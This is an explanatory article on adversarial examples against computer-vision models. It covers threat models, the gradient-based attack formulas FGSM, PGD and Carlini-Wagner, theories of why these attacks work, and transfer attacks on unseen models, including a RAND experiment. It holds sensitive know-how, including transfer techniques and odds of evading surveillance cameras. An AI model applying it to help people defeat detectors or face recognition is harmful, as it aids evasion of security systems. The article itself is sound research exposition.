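# Adversarial examples in computer vision and evasion by people with little expertise

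## What a vision system does and what an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has designed or altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In computer vision, the field concerned with software that interprets images, the input may be a photograph with slightly different pixel values, a road sign with stickers on it, or a person wearing a printed pattern in front of a camera. Researchers have studied such inputs since the early 2000s, first in spam filters and later in the neural networks that now recognise faces, read road signs and pick out people in surveillance footage. How much adversarial examples matter in practice depends on whether they still work when captured by a real camera, whether the attacker needs access to the model, how well defences work and how much skill the attack takes. These questions matter most when a system classifies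 people in an armed conflict, because an error can kill someone.

### From picture to label

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel in a grey image is a number, usually from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). Each pixel in a colour image is three such numbers, for red, green and blue. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 pixels, so software handles it as a list of 784 numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers.

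A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write it as f: ℝᵐ → {1, …, k}, meaning that it takes m pixel values and returns the number of one of k classes. The function has adjustable parameters, often many millions of them. Training adjusts these so that the function labels a large set of example images correctly as often as possible, without anyone writing a rule for what a panda looks like.

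A vision system uses the pixels of a picture to compute a score for every class, and its label is the class with the highest score. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of an output of 99.9% aeroplane and 0.1% cat, so the label is aeroplane. These percentages aren't reliable probabilities of being right, because a model can give a wrong class a very high score. A slight change to the picture changes the scores slightly but usually leaves the label the same, until a further change gives another class the highest score. Most attacks manipulate the scores to change the label.

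An object detector reports what things are and where they are. It considers many rectangular boxes of different sizes across the image, gives each a label and a confidence score, and drops those that score below a threshold the operator can set. Someone who wants to hide from a detector has to lower the score of every box that would otherwise mark them. For this reason, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes detectors as harder to attack than plain classifiers.

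A face recogniser usually turns each face into a descriptor, typically a list of some hundreds of numbers, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. It is trained to give similar descriptors to photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones to photographs of different people. The system then measures the distance between a new face's descriptor and those on file, and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold. A person has to move their descriptor away from their own entry to go unrecognised, or towards someone else's to impersonate them.

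### What counts as an adversarial example

OpenAI defined an adversarial example broadly, as an input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts this definition and concludes that what matters is that an adversary supplied the input, and the image need not be special. Much of the literature uses a narrower definition. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. In symbols, if x is the original image, y its correct label and δ the change (the perturbation), then f(x + δ) ≠ y although δ is small. A common way to define "small" is to forbid any pixel value from changing by more than a limit, ε.

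The broad definition is more useful for security. Someone who wants to get past a camera has no reason to keep the change small unless a human onlooker would object to it. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop the picture, or re-film it from a television screen, to get past a copyright filter. Their viewers can see the alteration but put up with it.

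Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. If they were, nobody could make one for humans, because changing what a person thinks a picture shows means changing what that person perceives. To try to make some for humans, they used ten image classifiers with an added layer that imitates the blur of the human retina. They computed changes that pushed pictures of cats towards "dog", spiders towards "snake" and broccoli towards "cabbage", and vice versa. Pixel values moved by up to 32 steps on a scale of 255, which is noticeable on a screen. In the best-known adversarial image, a panda that a classifier labels a gibbon, the change is smaller than one step. The attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time against two other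 classifiers that were not used to design them.

Thirty-eight volunteers then saw such pictures for about 63 milliseconds each and chose between two answers. On average they made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the originals or with control pictures, to which the researchers had added the same perturbation upside down. Poorer image quality therefore cannot explain the whole effect, which was modest. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse on the altered pictures than on the control, and for spiders and snakes the difference was borderline. With unlimited time, people generally named the pictures correctly. The changes were visible throughout, but the pictures were still adversarial examples for the machines.

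In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) likewise describe the idea that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed as the field's main misconception about evasion. The smallest change that flips a label is a good measure of a model's sensitivity, but an attacker has no reason to stop there. An attacker will instead make as large a change as the situation allows, so that the model gives the wrong label with high confidence.

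### Evasion, poisoning and ordinary error

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that is already trained and in use, for example by painting a lorry so that a detector misses it. The model itself is unchanged. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the model learns something false. Adding mislabelled pictures of lorries to the detector's training data would be poisoning. A backdoor attack combines the two. The attacker trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small white square, and shows it the trigger later. Evasion may require no more than standing in front of the camera, whereas poisoning requires access to the model or the supply of training data.

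Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. A classifier that is right on 95% of ordinary pictures is wrong on one in twenty, and Vassilev and colleagues leave this kind of plain inaccuracy outside their subject. Natural changes such as snow, fog, motion blur or a new type of camera also cause errors. Data gathered at a different time from the training data, and perhaps under different conditions, is called "out-of-distribution". Snow may well cause more errors than many attacks do, but nobody aims it at the pixels where the model is weakest, and its pattern does not change in response when the operator retrains the model on winter pictures.

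An experiment by Szegedy and colleagues illustrates how much more effective designed perturbations are than random noise. They added heavy random noise to MNIST digits, with a standard deviation of 1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Designed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth as much, reduced accuracy to 0%. The procedure searched for the distortion at which every digit failed, so the finding is how little distortion that took, not the 0% itself. These were small networks on an easy task, so the exact ratio will not carry over to other models.

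In practice, adversarial examples are hard to separate from ordinary errors. If a detector misses a man in a coat, the picture doesn't show whether he wore the coat to fool the detector or to keep warm. Gilmer and colleagues find it unclear that small designed perturbations are a different kind of security problem from a model's other errors. Their doubt is reasonable, because an attacker who learns that a detector fails in fog can wait for fog. A system's ordinary errors therefore affect its security, whether or not anyone has computed an attack against it.

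### Goal, knowledge and means

The danger of an attack depends on who carries it out and under what conditions. Security researchers describe both in a threat model, which Biggio and Roli base on what the attacker wants, knows, and can change.

The attacker's goal may be to hide something, as with the pirated boxing match, which should pass through the filter undetected. It may also be to impersonate someone. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that made face-recognition systems mistake the wearer for another person, or fail to recognise the wearer at all. Or the attacker may accept any error, such as a picture of a cat being classified as anything other than a cat. An attack that needs one particular wrong answer t, so that f(x + δ) = t, is usually called "targeted", and one that accepts any wrong answer is called "untargeted". Every targeted success would also count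 as an untargeted one, so success rates for the two are not comparable.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. At one extreme is the white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters and training data. At the other is the black-box attack, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box tests show a defender the worst case, while black-box tests come closer to the position of an outsider, although Biggio and Roli object to saying that such an outsider knows nothing. Anyone who attacks an animal image classifier, for example, knows that its input is pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals.

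An attacker's means are what they can alter and what they must keep intact. Some attackers can edit the image file, while others can only change the scene in front of the camera. Some can choose their starting picture, while others have to work with the one they get. It also matters whether a person is watching. For a facial disguise, Gilmer and colleagues suggest letting the attacker look like anyone, as long as no one notices the mask. The per-pixel limit ε applies to a quite different situation, in which the attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. Someone on the street faces nearly the opposite limits, because they can change their coat completely but can't alter the pixels of the wall behind them.

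### Measuring success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack has altered them. If the attack starts only from images that the model had right, the three are linked:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

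If a classifier has a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack succeeds on 75% of the images it classifies correctly, its robust accuracy is 20%. Robust accuracy is always measured against one attack at one strength, and a better attack may lower it. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the strength of the attack. In their example of two hypothetical classifiers, the one that is more accurate on clean images is less accurate once the perturbations grow.

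Errors by detectors and face recognisers can be divided further into false negatives and false positives. A false negative is a failure to report something that is there, and a false positive is a report of something that is not there. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold produces fewer false negatives and more false positives. A person who hides from a detector causes a false negative, and a person who passes for someone else at a face-recognition gate causes a false positive. An attack that makes a detector label a person as a dog causes both errors, because the detector misses the person and reports a dog that does not exist.

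Success rates often refer to single images, but a surveillance camera records the same person many times. The invented figures below give the chance of evading the whole system with a pattern that hides its wearer in 90% or 99% of single images, assuming each image is an independent trial.

| Images taken | Detections needed for an alarm | Escape, if 90% of images miss the wearer | Escape, if 99% do |
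|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 1 | 35% | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 10 | 3 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The 35% is 0.9 to the tenth power. At 25 images a second, a hundred images take four seconds, and by then a pattern with a 90% chance of escaping detection in each image is almost certain to have failed. This calculation understates the attacker's chances because it assumes that the images are independent. Successive images resemble each other, so misses come in runs. If every image had the same result, the chance of escape would stay at 90% however long the camera ran. Real systems fall between these two cases. The last row shows that the operator's own rules can help the attacker, since a system that waits for three detections to avoid false alarms is easier to escape than a single image.

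### From spam filters to neural networks

The attackers in the early studies were spammers. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers learned to fool filters by adding harmless words to their emails and breaking up telltale words with punctuation. The paper treats this as a game in which every alteration is penalized, so a spammer stops while the message can still sell the product. Its examples of similar contests include aerial surveillance, where the targets use camouflage. Biggio and Roli date the field from this work, though Vassilev and colleagues mention a forerunner from 1988.

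Many of those filters were linear: they added up a weight for each word, so an attacker could tell from the weights which words to change. For some years the idea spread that nonlinear models would be safer. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 test in which the most aggressive evasion the testers could think of got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. They argue that this was the wrong attack for the model. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues evaded nonlinear detectors of malicious PDFs, including neural networks. They followed the gradient of the detector's score, which is the direction in which a small change to the input changes the score most. They aimed for confident errors because an input that only just evades detection fails once the operator tightens the threshold.

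Szegedy and colleagues independently reached a similar method in the same year. They wanted to understand what neural networks had learned about objects, not to study security, and they looked for the smallest change that would turn one class into another. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected the objects or the background to change visibly. Instead, they got ordinary-looking photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich". They named such images "adversarial examples", and the term has been associated with invisible changes ever since.

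## How adversarial examples are computed and why they exist

Szegedy and colleagues used a slow numerical search to compute each of their adversarial images. A year later, two of them helped develop a method that takes a single step. It uses the gradient, which developers also use to train neural networks.

### The gradient of the loss

Training requires a measure of how wrong a model is, called the loss, L(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's parameters, x is the pixel values of an image and y is its correct label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. For an image of a panda, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "panda" a probability of 90%, and about 4.6 if it gives 1%.

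During training, software calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and does the same calculation for the pixel values. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), which has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. If the entry for a pixel's red value is positive, slightly increasing that value raises the loss, and if it is negative, slightly decreasing the value does. One backward pass through the network computes all 150,528 entries for a 224 by 224 colour image.

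Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the adversarial image and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. The sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The size of the entry does not matter because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so leaving an unimportant pixel unchanged would not allow a larger change elsewhere.

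This formula produced the panda image that was classified as a gibbon. With ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, the method made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the altered digits, but they can see the change.

### Repeating the step

The gradient describes the slope at one particular image. After a step the slope is different, and the old direction may no longer be the best one. Projected gradient descent, usually credited to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write it as

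x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps and α is the size of a step. Π is the projection, which pulls any pixel value that has strayed too far back to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 and may change by 8. If a step takes it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. Stevinson and colleagues used 50 steps and five restarts, since a search that gets stuck from one starting point may succeed from another. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label with the desired one and moves down the slope instead of up.

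Both methods fix the size of the change and look for the greatest damage. The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published in 2017 looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. In its best-known form it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The perturbation is δ, and ‖δ‖² is the sum of its squared entries. Zᵢ is the score of class i before the network converts scores into probabilities. The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. With κ at zero, g stops falling once the score of t matches the highest other score, and after that only shrinking δ can reduce the total. With a larger κ, g keeps falling until t leads by that margin. The constant c sets the balance between keeping δ small and lowering g, and the attack tries several values to find the smallest that works. The attack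 uses scores instead of probabilities because a very confident network's probabilities hardly respond to small changes in the input, which can leave the attacker with a gradient close to zero.

### A worked example

A very simple classifier shows how changes too small to see can reverse a decision. It multiplies each pixel value xᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight wᵢ and adds the results to get a score s. The probability of "panda" is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so a positive score means panda and a negative one means something else. The image has 150,528 pixel values, and the weights are a mix of positive and negative numbers with an average absolute value of 0.01.

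Now every pixel value moves by 1/255, one step on the usual scale of brightness. If each moves against the sign of its weight, every change pushes the score down, and the total is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Goodfellow and colleagues express the change in the score as ε·m·n, the size of the change to each input times the average weight times the number of inputs. When an image's score drops from +2 to about −3.9, the classifier's confidence that it shows a panda falls from 88% to 2%.

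If the signs are random instead, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values. If all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.015, and the image's score stays close to +2. The aligned change shifts the score 388 times as much, although it changes each pixel value by the same amount.

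| Image | Pixel values | Shift if aligned | Typical shift if random | Confidence after the aligned change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, 28 by 28 | 784 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 88% |
| Colour, 32 by 32 | 3,072 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 87% |
| Colour, 224 by 224 | 150,528 | 5.9 | 0.015 | 2% |

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for changing a linear score from s to -s: each input must move by 2|s| divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example, that is about two thirds of a brightness step, and half of that brings the score to zero. The attacker could also bring the score to zero by moving about 51,000 of the pixel values by one full step and leaving the other two thirds unchanged.

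The table uses an average weight of 0.01 for every image size, which exaggerates the contrast, because a classifier for small images would normally have larger weights. But real linear classifiers do fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on altered ones, again with ε at a quarter of the range.

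### Near-linearity in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks inherit this weakness because they are too close to linear. Designers choose nearly linear components because these are easy to train. A common one, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks were too irregular, with adversarial examples in small pockets between ordinary images.

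The success of a one-step attack is evidence for this, since a single step along the slope should fail on a very bumpy surface. When the researchers increased ε along the attack direction, a network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. They also tested a radial basis function network, which gives a confident answer only near patterns it has stored. The attack still caused errors on 55.4% of digits, but the average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

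Later measurements count against the strict version of this account. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, whereas they should lie in the same one if near-linearity were the full explanation. It also reports that the network bends more along the attack direction than along random directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that if networks were nearly linear, attacks that take repeated steps should have little advantage over a single step, but in practice they work better. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed instead that the boundary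 between two classes tilts along directions in which real images hardly vary, until it passes close to the images.

A weaker version of the linear account still holds despite these objections. Small changes can add up across several regions as long as the slopes roughly agree. This explains why a steep direction is dangerous, but not why training produces steep slopes in directions that look like noise to people.

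### Predictive features that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that many of these directions carry real information. Training favours any pattern that correlates with the correct label, whether a pair of ears or a texture too faint for people to notice.

They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

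E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but non-robust. It helps the model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can manipulate it to make the model misclassify an image.

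In their main experiment, the researchers replaced the label of each training picture with a deliberately wrong one, chosen either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog. They then altered each picture slightly until an ordinary classifier gave it the new label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. A new network trained only on this collection performed well on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

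The new network can't have learned this from anything a person would see in the pictures. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned from the visible content would call dog shapes "cat" and get every real dog wrong. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions of the experiment and confirmed that the networks learned something that carries over to ordinary pictures.

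Later work has given less support to a companion experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a robust model. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had some resistance to attack, which suggested that the weakness comes partly from the data. When Crawford and colleagues tried this with changes of up to 8/255, the network's robust accuracy was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contained non-robust features.

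Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite one researcher who built some that do not. Crawford and colleagues tried to measure what proportion do. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. If an adversarial image also changed the outputs of these four, it had probably altered a feature that all the networks used. Otherwise, it exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network, which they call a bug. The weakest attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones mostly relied on features.

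Images from an ordinary attack survive small changes much better than bugs, which are images made specifically to affect one network and no others. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to both kinds. Afterwards, 95% of the images from an ordinary attack kept their wrong label, compared with 4% of the bugs, and 86% of the bugs went back to the correct label. The tests covered only two collections of small images and one family of networks, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. Still, an attack in front of a camera has to survive changes of angle and lighting, so bugs are a poor basis for one.

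### The geometry of high-dimensional data

Some mathematicians have argued that adversarial examples would exist even for a perfect classifier, because images have so many dimensions. In a cube with sides of length 1, about 6% of the volume lies within 0.01 of a face. In a cube with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, practically all of the volume does. More generally, if a set fills at least half of such a cube, almost every other point is close to it. A classifier with several classes usually gives each one less than half the cube, so the other classes together fill more than half, and almost every image should be close to the region of some other class.

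Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examine a theorem of this type by Ali Shafahi and colleagues. It states that an image is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example nearby with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ))

where n is the number of pixel values, γ is the average squared change per pixel value, and U is the highest density that the images of the class reach anywhere in the cube. If the images were spread evenly, U would be 1. For 150,528 pixel values and an average change of one brightness step, the probability would then exceed 99.99%.

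Real images are far from evenly spread through the cube. Most points in it look like television static, and photographs of pumpkins occupy a tiny part of it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of such regions by fitting a box around at least 30,000 images per class, most of them altered copies of the originals. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, their estimate implies a value of U with roughly 35,000 digits. The theorem's lower bound on the probability is then negative, so it guarantees nothing about such images.

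They then tested the effect of image size directly by training 192 networks on three collections of images, each reduced to four sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side. For each network, they measured the smallest changes that fooled it on 90% of the images. For the most robust network at each size, the average squared change fell about sixfold between the smallest and largest photographs of food, and more than twentyfold for computer-generated pictures. This means the typical change to the food photographs fell from about 4.5 brightness steps to 1.9. The extra change needed to produce one particular wrong label also shrank as the images grew.

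Larger images were thus easier to attack, as the geometric argument predicts, although its central assumption is false. The number of pixel values rose 39-fold. The squared change per value would have fallen by the same factor if the total had stayed constant, but it fell by less in these comparisons. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

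Salvatore and colleagues study the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat", including those that no person would call a cat. They sample this set by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident, then count the directions in which the samples vary substantially. For a standard network with 150,528 inputs, they found over 130,000 such directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. A set that extends in so many directions passes close to almost any image.

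Across 18 networks trained on small photographs, those with higher robust accuracy had classes with fewer dimensions. Even the most robust network's classes had about 250, while the real photographs had about 10. This is a correlation, and the two quantities are not independent. The search for each sample starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the sample is still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly every direction. The large number of dimensions may therefore partly measure the same vulnerability it is supposed to explain.

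### The way the task is posed

Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, argue that adversarial examples arise from the task itself. Images can change continuously, but a classifier has to give each one a label from a fixed list. If a picture of a pig gradually morphs into a picture of an airliner, the label must change at some point, and just before that point a tiny change to the image is enough to change it. This holds for every classifier with more than one label, including a human being.

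The argument is correct but proves little because, as Turnbull and Čevora acknowledge, instability near a boundary does no harm if few images lie there. The puzzle is why ordinary, unambiguous photographs lie so close to a boundary. Their other points are more practical. Training sets often give only one label to a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog, which forces an arbitrary choice. A photograph also loses information about the object, such as its size, so very different things can look alike.

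They calculate that the unstable share of image space shrinks as resolution rises, and recommend larger images as a partial remedy. Experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest the opposite. The experiments are the better guide because attackers start from photographs or real scenes, while the calculation covers all of image space, where a random point is not a photograph.

### Features that share neurons

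The most active line of work in 2025 and 2026 is about how networks store what they have learned. A feature such as "fur" often corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activity, and a layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. Stevinson and colleagues give the example of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, which has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. Some directions must therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition.

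Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, then a reading of feature j gives

aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is leakage from all the others. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the leakage is small. But an attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features inside the network so that their leakage adds up, as the small changes did in the linear example. If 200 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 1.

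Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy models that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons. Making each feature rarer in the data led the models to store more features and made them easier to attack, while training the models to resist attacks led them to store fewer. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of training against attacks, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition there, and they had to infer the amount of superposition from how well another program could separate the network's activity into individual features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that vulnerability in toy models rose more than threefold, but cautions that the formula for the attack does not by itself show that superposition is the cause.

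Stevinson and colleagues showed that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable. In their toy task, models with fewer dimensions than classes had adversarial examples, and the attacks closely matched those the researchers had calculated from the overlaps. When a model had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a bottleneck just before the final decision in image classifiers. When the bottleneck had only two numbers to represent ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten numbers, the correlation was 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on those networks, so something other than overlap between the final classes must have contributed. The researchers therefore describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.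 The two-number bottleneck also reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 59%, so the strongest result comes from a network too inaccurate for practical use.

Salvatore and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that there was still no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. The explanations are partly compatible. For example, a network could store a faint but predictive texture in directions that overlap with others, and an attacker could exploit it through many small, nearly linear effects. The explanations differ on what developers would have to sacrifice to fix the weakness. They might be able to remove the blind spots of a single network without losing accuracy. But if the weakness comes from features that really do predict the label, or from the sharing that lets a small network store many features, a more robust network has to be less accurate or less compact.

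### People who see an image for a fraction of a second

If some perturbations contain real features of the target class, they might affect people too. The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues with briefly shown pictures offers some evidence that they do. People made more mistakes on altered pictures of cats and dogs, and the experiment also included a condition in which neither available answer was correct. For example, volunteers saw an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation merely spoiled the picture, they should have chosen each answer half the time. They chose the answer the perturbation favoured more than half the time in all three groups of pictures, most clearly for spiders and snakes. The bias was significant in their quicker responses but not in the slowest third.

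The result shows that image classifiers and people who see an image only briefly are sensitive to some of the same changes. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues better than the idea that every adversarial example is a quirk of one network. It does not show that invisible changes influence people, because pixel values moved by up to 40 steps out of 255 in this condition, even more than in the other tests. When the researchers looked at the pictures afterwards, they noticed disrupted edges, stronger contrast and altered textures, much like the changes an illustrator might make to give a cat a more doglike appearance.

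The experiment also leaves open how robust people are when they have time to look. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect did not extend to unhurried viewing. The brain may correct its first impression through feedback connections that these classifiers lack, in which case engineers could learn from how it does so. Or there may be images that fool people even when they have time to look, but that attacks designed on such classifiers do not find. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain, so the researchers could only design their images on computer models and test whether they also fooled people.

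## Attacking a model without access to it

The attacks described so far need the model's gradient, which nobody can compute without the model's parameters. The operator of a police camera or a military drone has good reason to keep the parameters secret. An outsider can still design the attack on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the target. Alternatively, they can submit images to the target and use its outputs to improve the attack gradually.

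### Designing the attack on a surrogate

In a transfer attack, the attacker downloads or trains a model that performs a similar task to the target. They have full access to this model's gradient, which they use to compute an adversarial example, and then they submit the example to the target. They don't use the target before this last step, so its operator gets no warning.

Transfer works when the two models share a weakness. If a perturbation contains patterns that really do predict the wrong label, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, it should affect any model that has learned those patterns. But a perturbation can also exploit quirks of the surrogate, and optimising it harder tends to make it exploit more of them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) show this in a large comparison of attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They computed untargeted attacks on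 ResNet-50 for 1,000 images, changing pixel values by at most 16 steps out of 255, and tested the resulting images on other networks. VGG-16, like ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. ViT is a transformer, which cuts the image into patches and compares each patch with all the others.

| Attack computed on ResNet-50 | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on VGG-16 | Success on ViT |
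|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Repeated steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS, the best method for transfer | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Repeating the step doubled the success rate on the surrogate and lowered it on both of the other networks. Momentum partly corrects this by keeping a running total of past gradients:

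gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attack then moves each pixel value according to the sign of g. The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and the division gives each new gradient the same weight. Directions that recur from step to step therefore build up, while those that appear only briefly cancel out. Other methods average the gradient over many altered copies of the image, such as resized, shifted or rescaled ones, so that a change has to work on all of them. OPS combines such transformations with random perturbations.

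*Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that networks hardened by adversarial training make better surrogates than ordinary ones, including when attacks cross between convolutional networks and transformers. This fits the idea that networks share features, since fooling a hardened network requires changing something that other networks also rely on.

These are averages over many images, and an attacker may have only one. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) examined how much transfer depends on chance, using 102 networks that shared a design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the study as finding it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model.

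### RAND's experiment on attacker knowledge

Most studies give the attacker either full knowledge of the target or none. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested levels of knowledge in between. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes. The network classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times with the fast gradient sign method, each time changing what they assumed the attacker knew.

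| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack | Loss in percentage points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 8% | 65 | 89% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% | 63 | 86% |
| Training data only | 16% | 57 | 78% |
| Architecture only | 15% | 58 | 79% |
| Neither | 18% | 55 | 75% |

Even the least informed attacker left the network barely useful, with an accuracy of 18% when random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Zhang and colleagues then heavily blurred the pictures on which this attacker trained the surrogate, to imitate a different sensor or resolution. The blurring raised the target's accuracy by only 2 points, to 20%.

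On this evidence, the benefit of secrecy is about 10 points, but the experiment probably understates it. The attacker who lacked the training data seems to have used other pictures from CIFAR-10, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the collection may be so uniform that the surrogate closely resembled the target. It is also unclear how wrong the attacker's guess about the architecture was, because the main text gives the target 64 hidden layers and the surrogate 32, while a note describes the target as a simple three-layer network.

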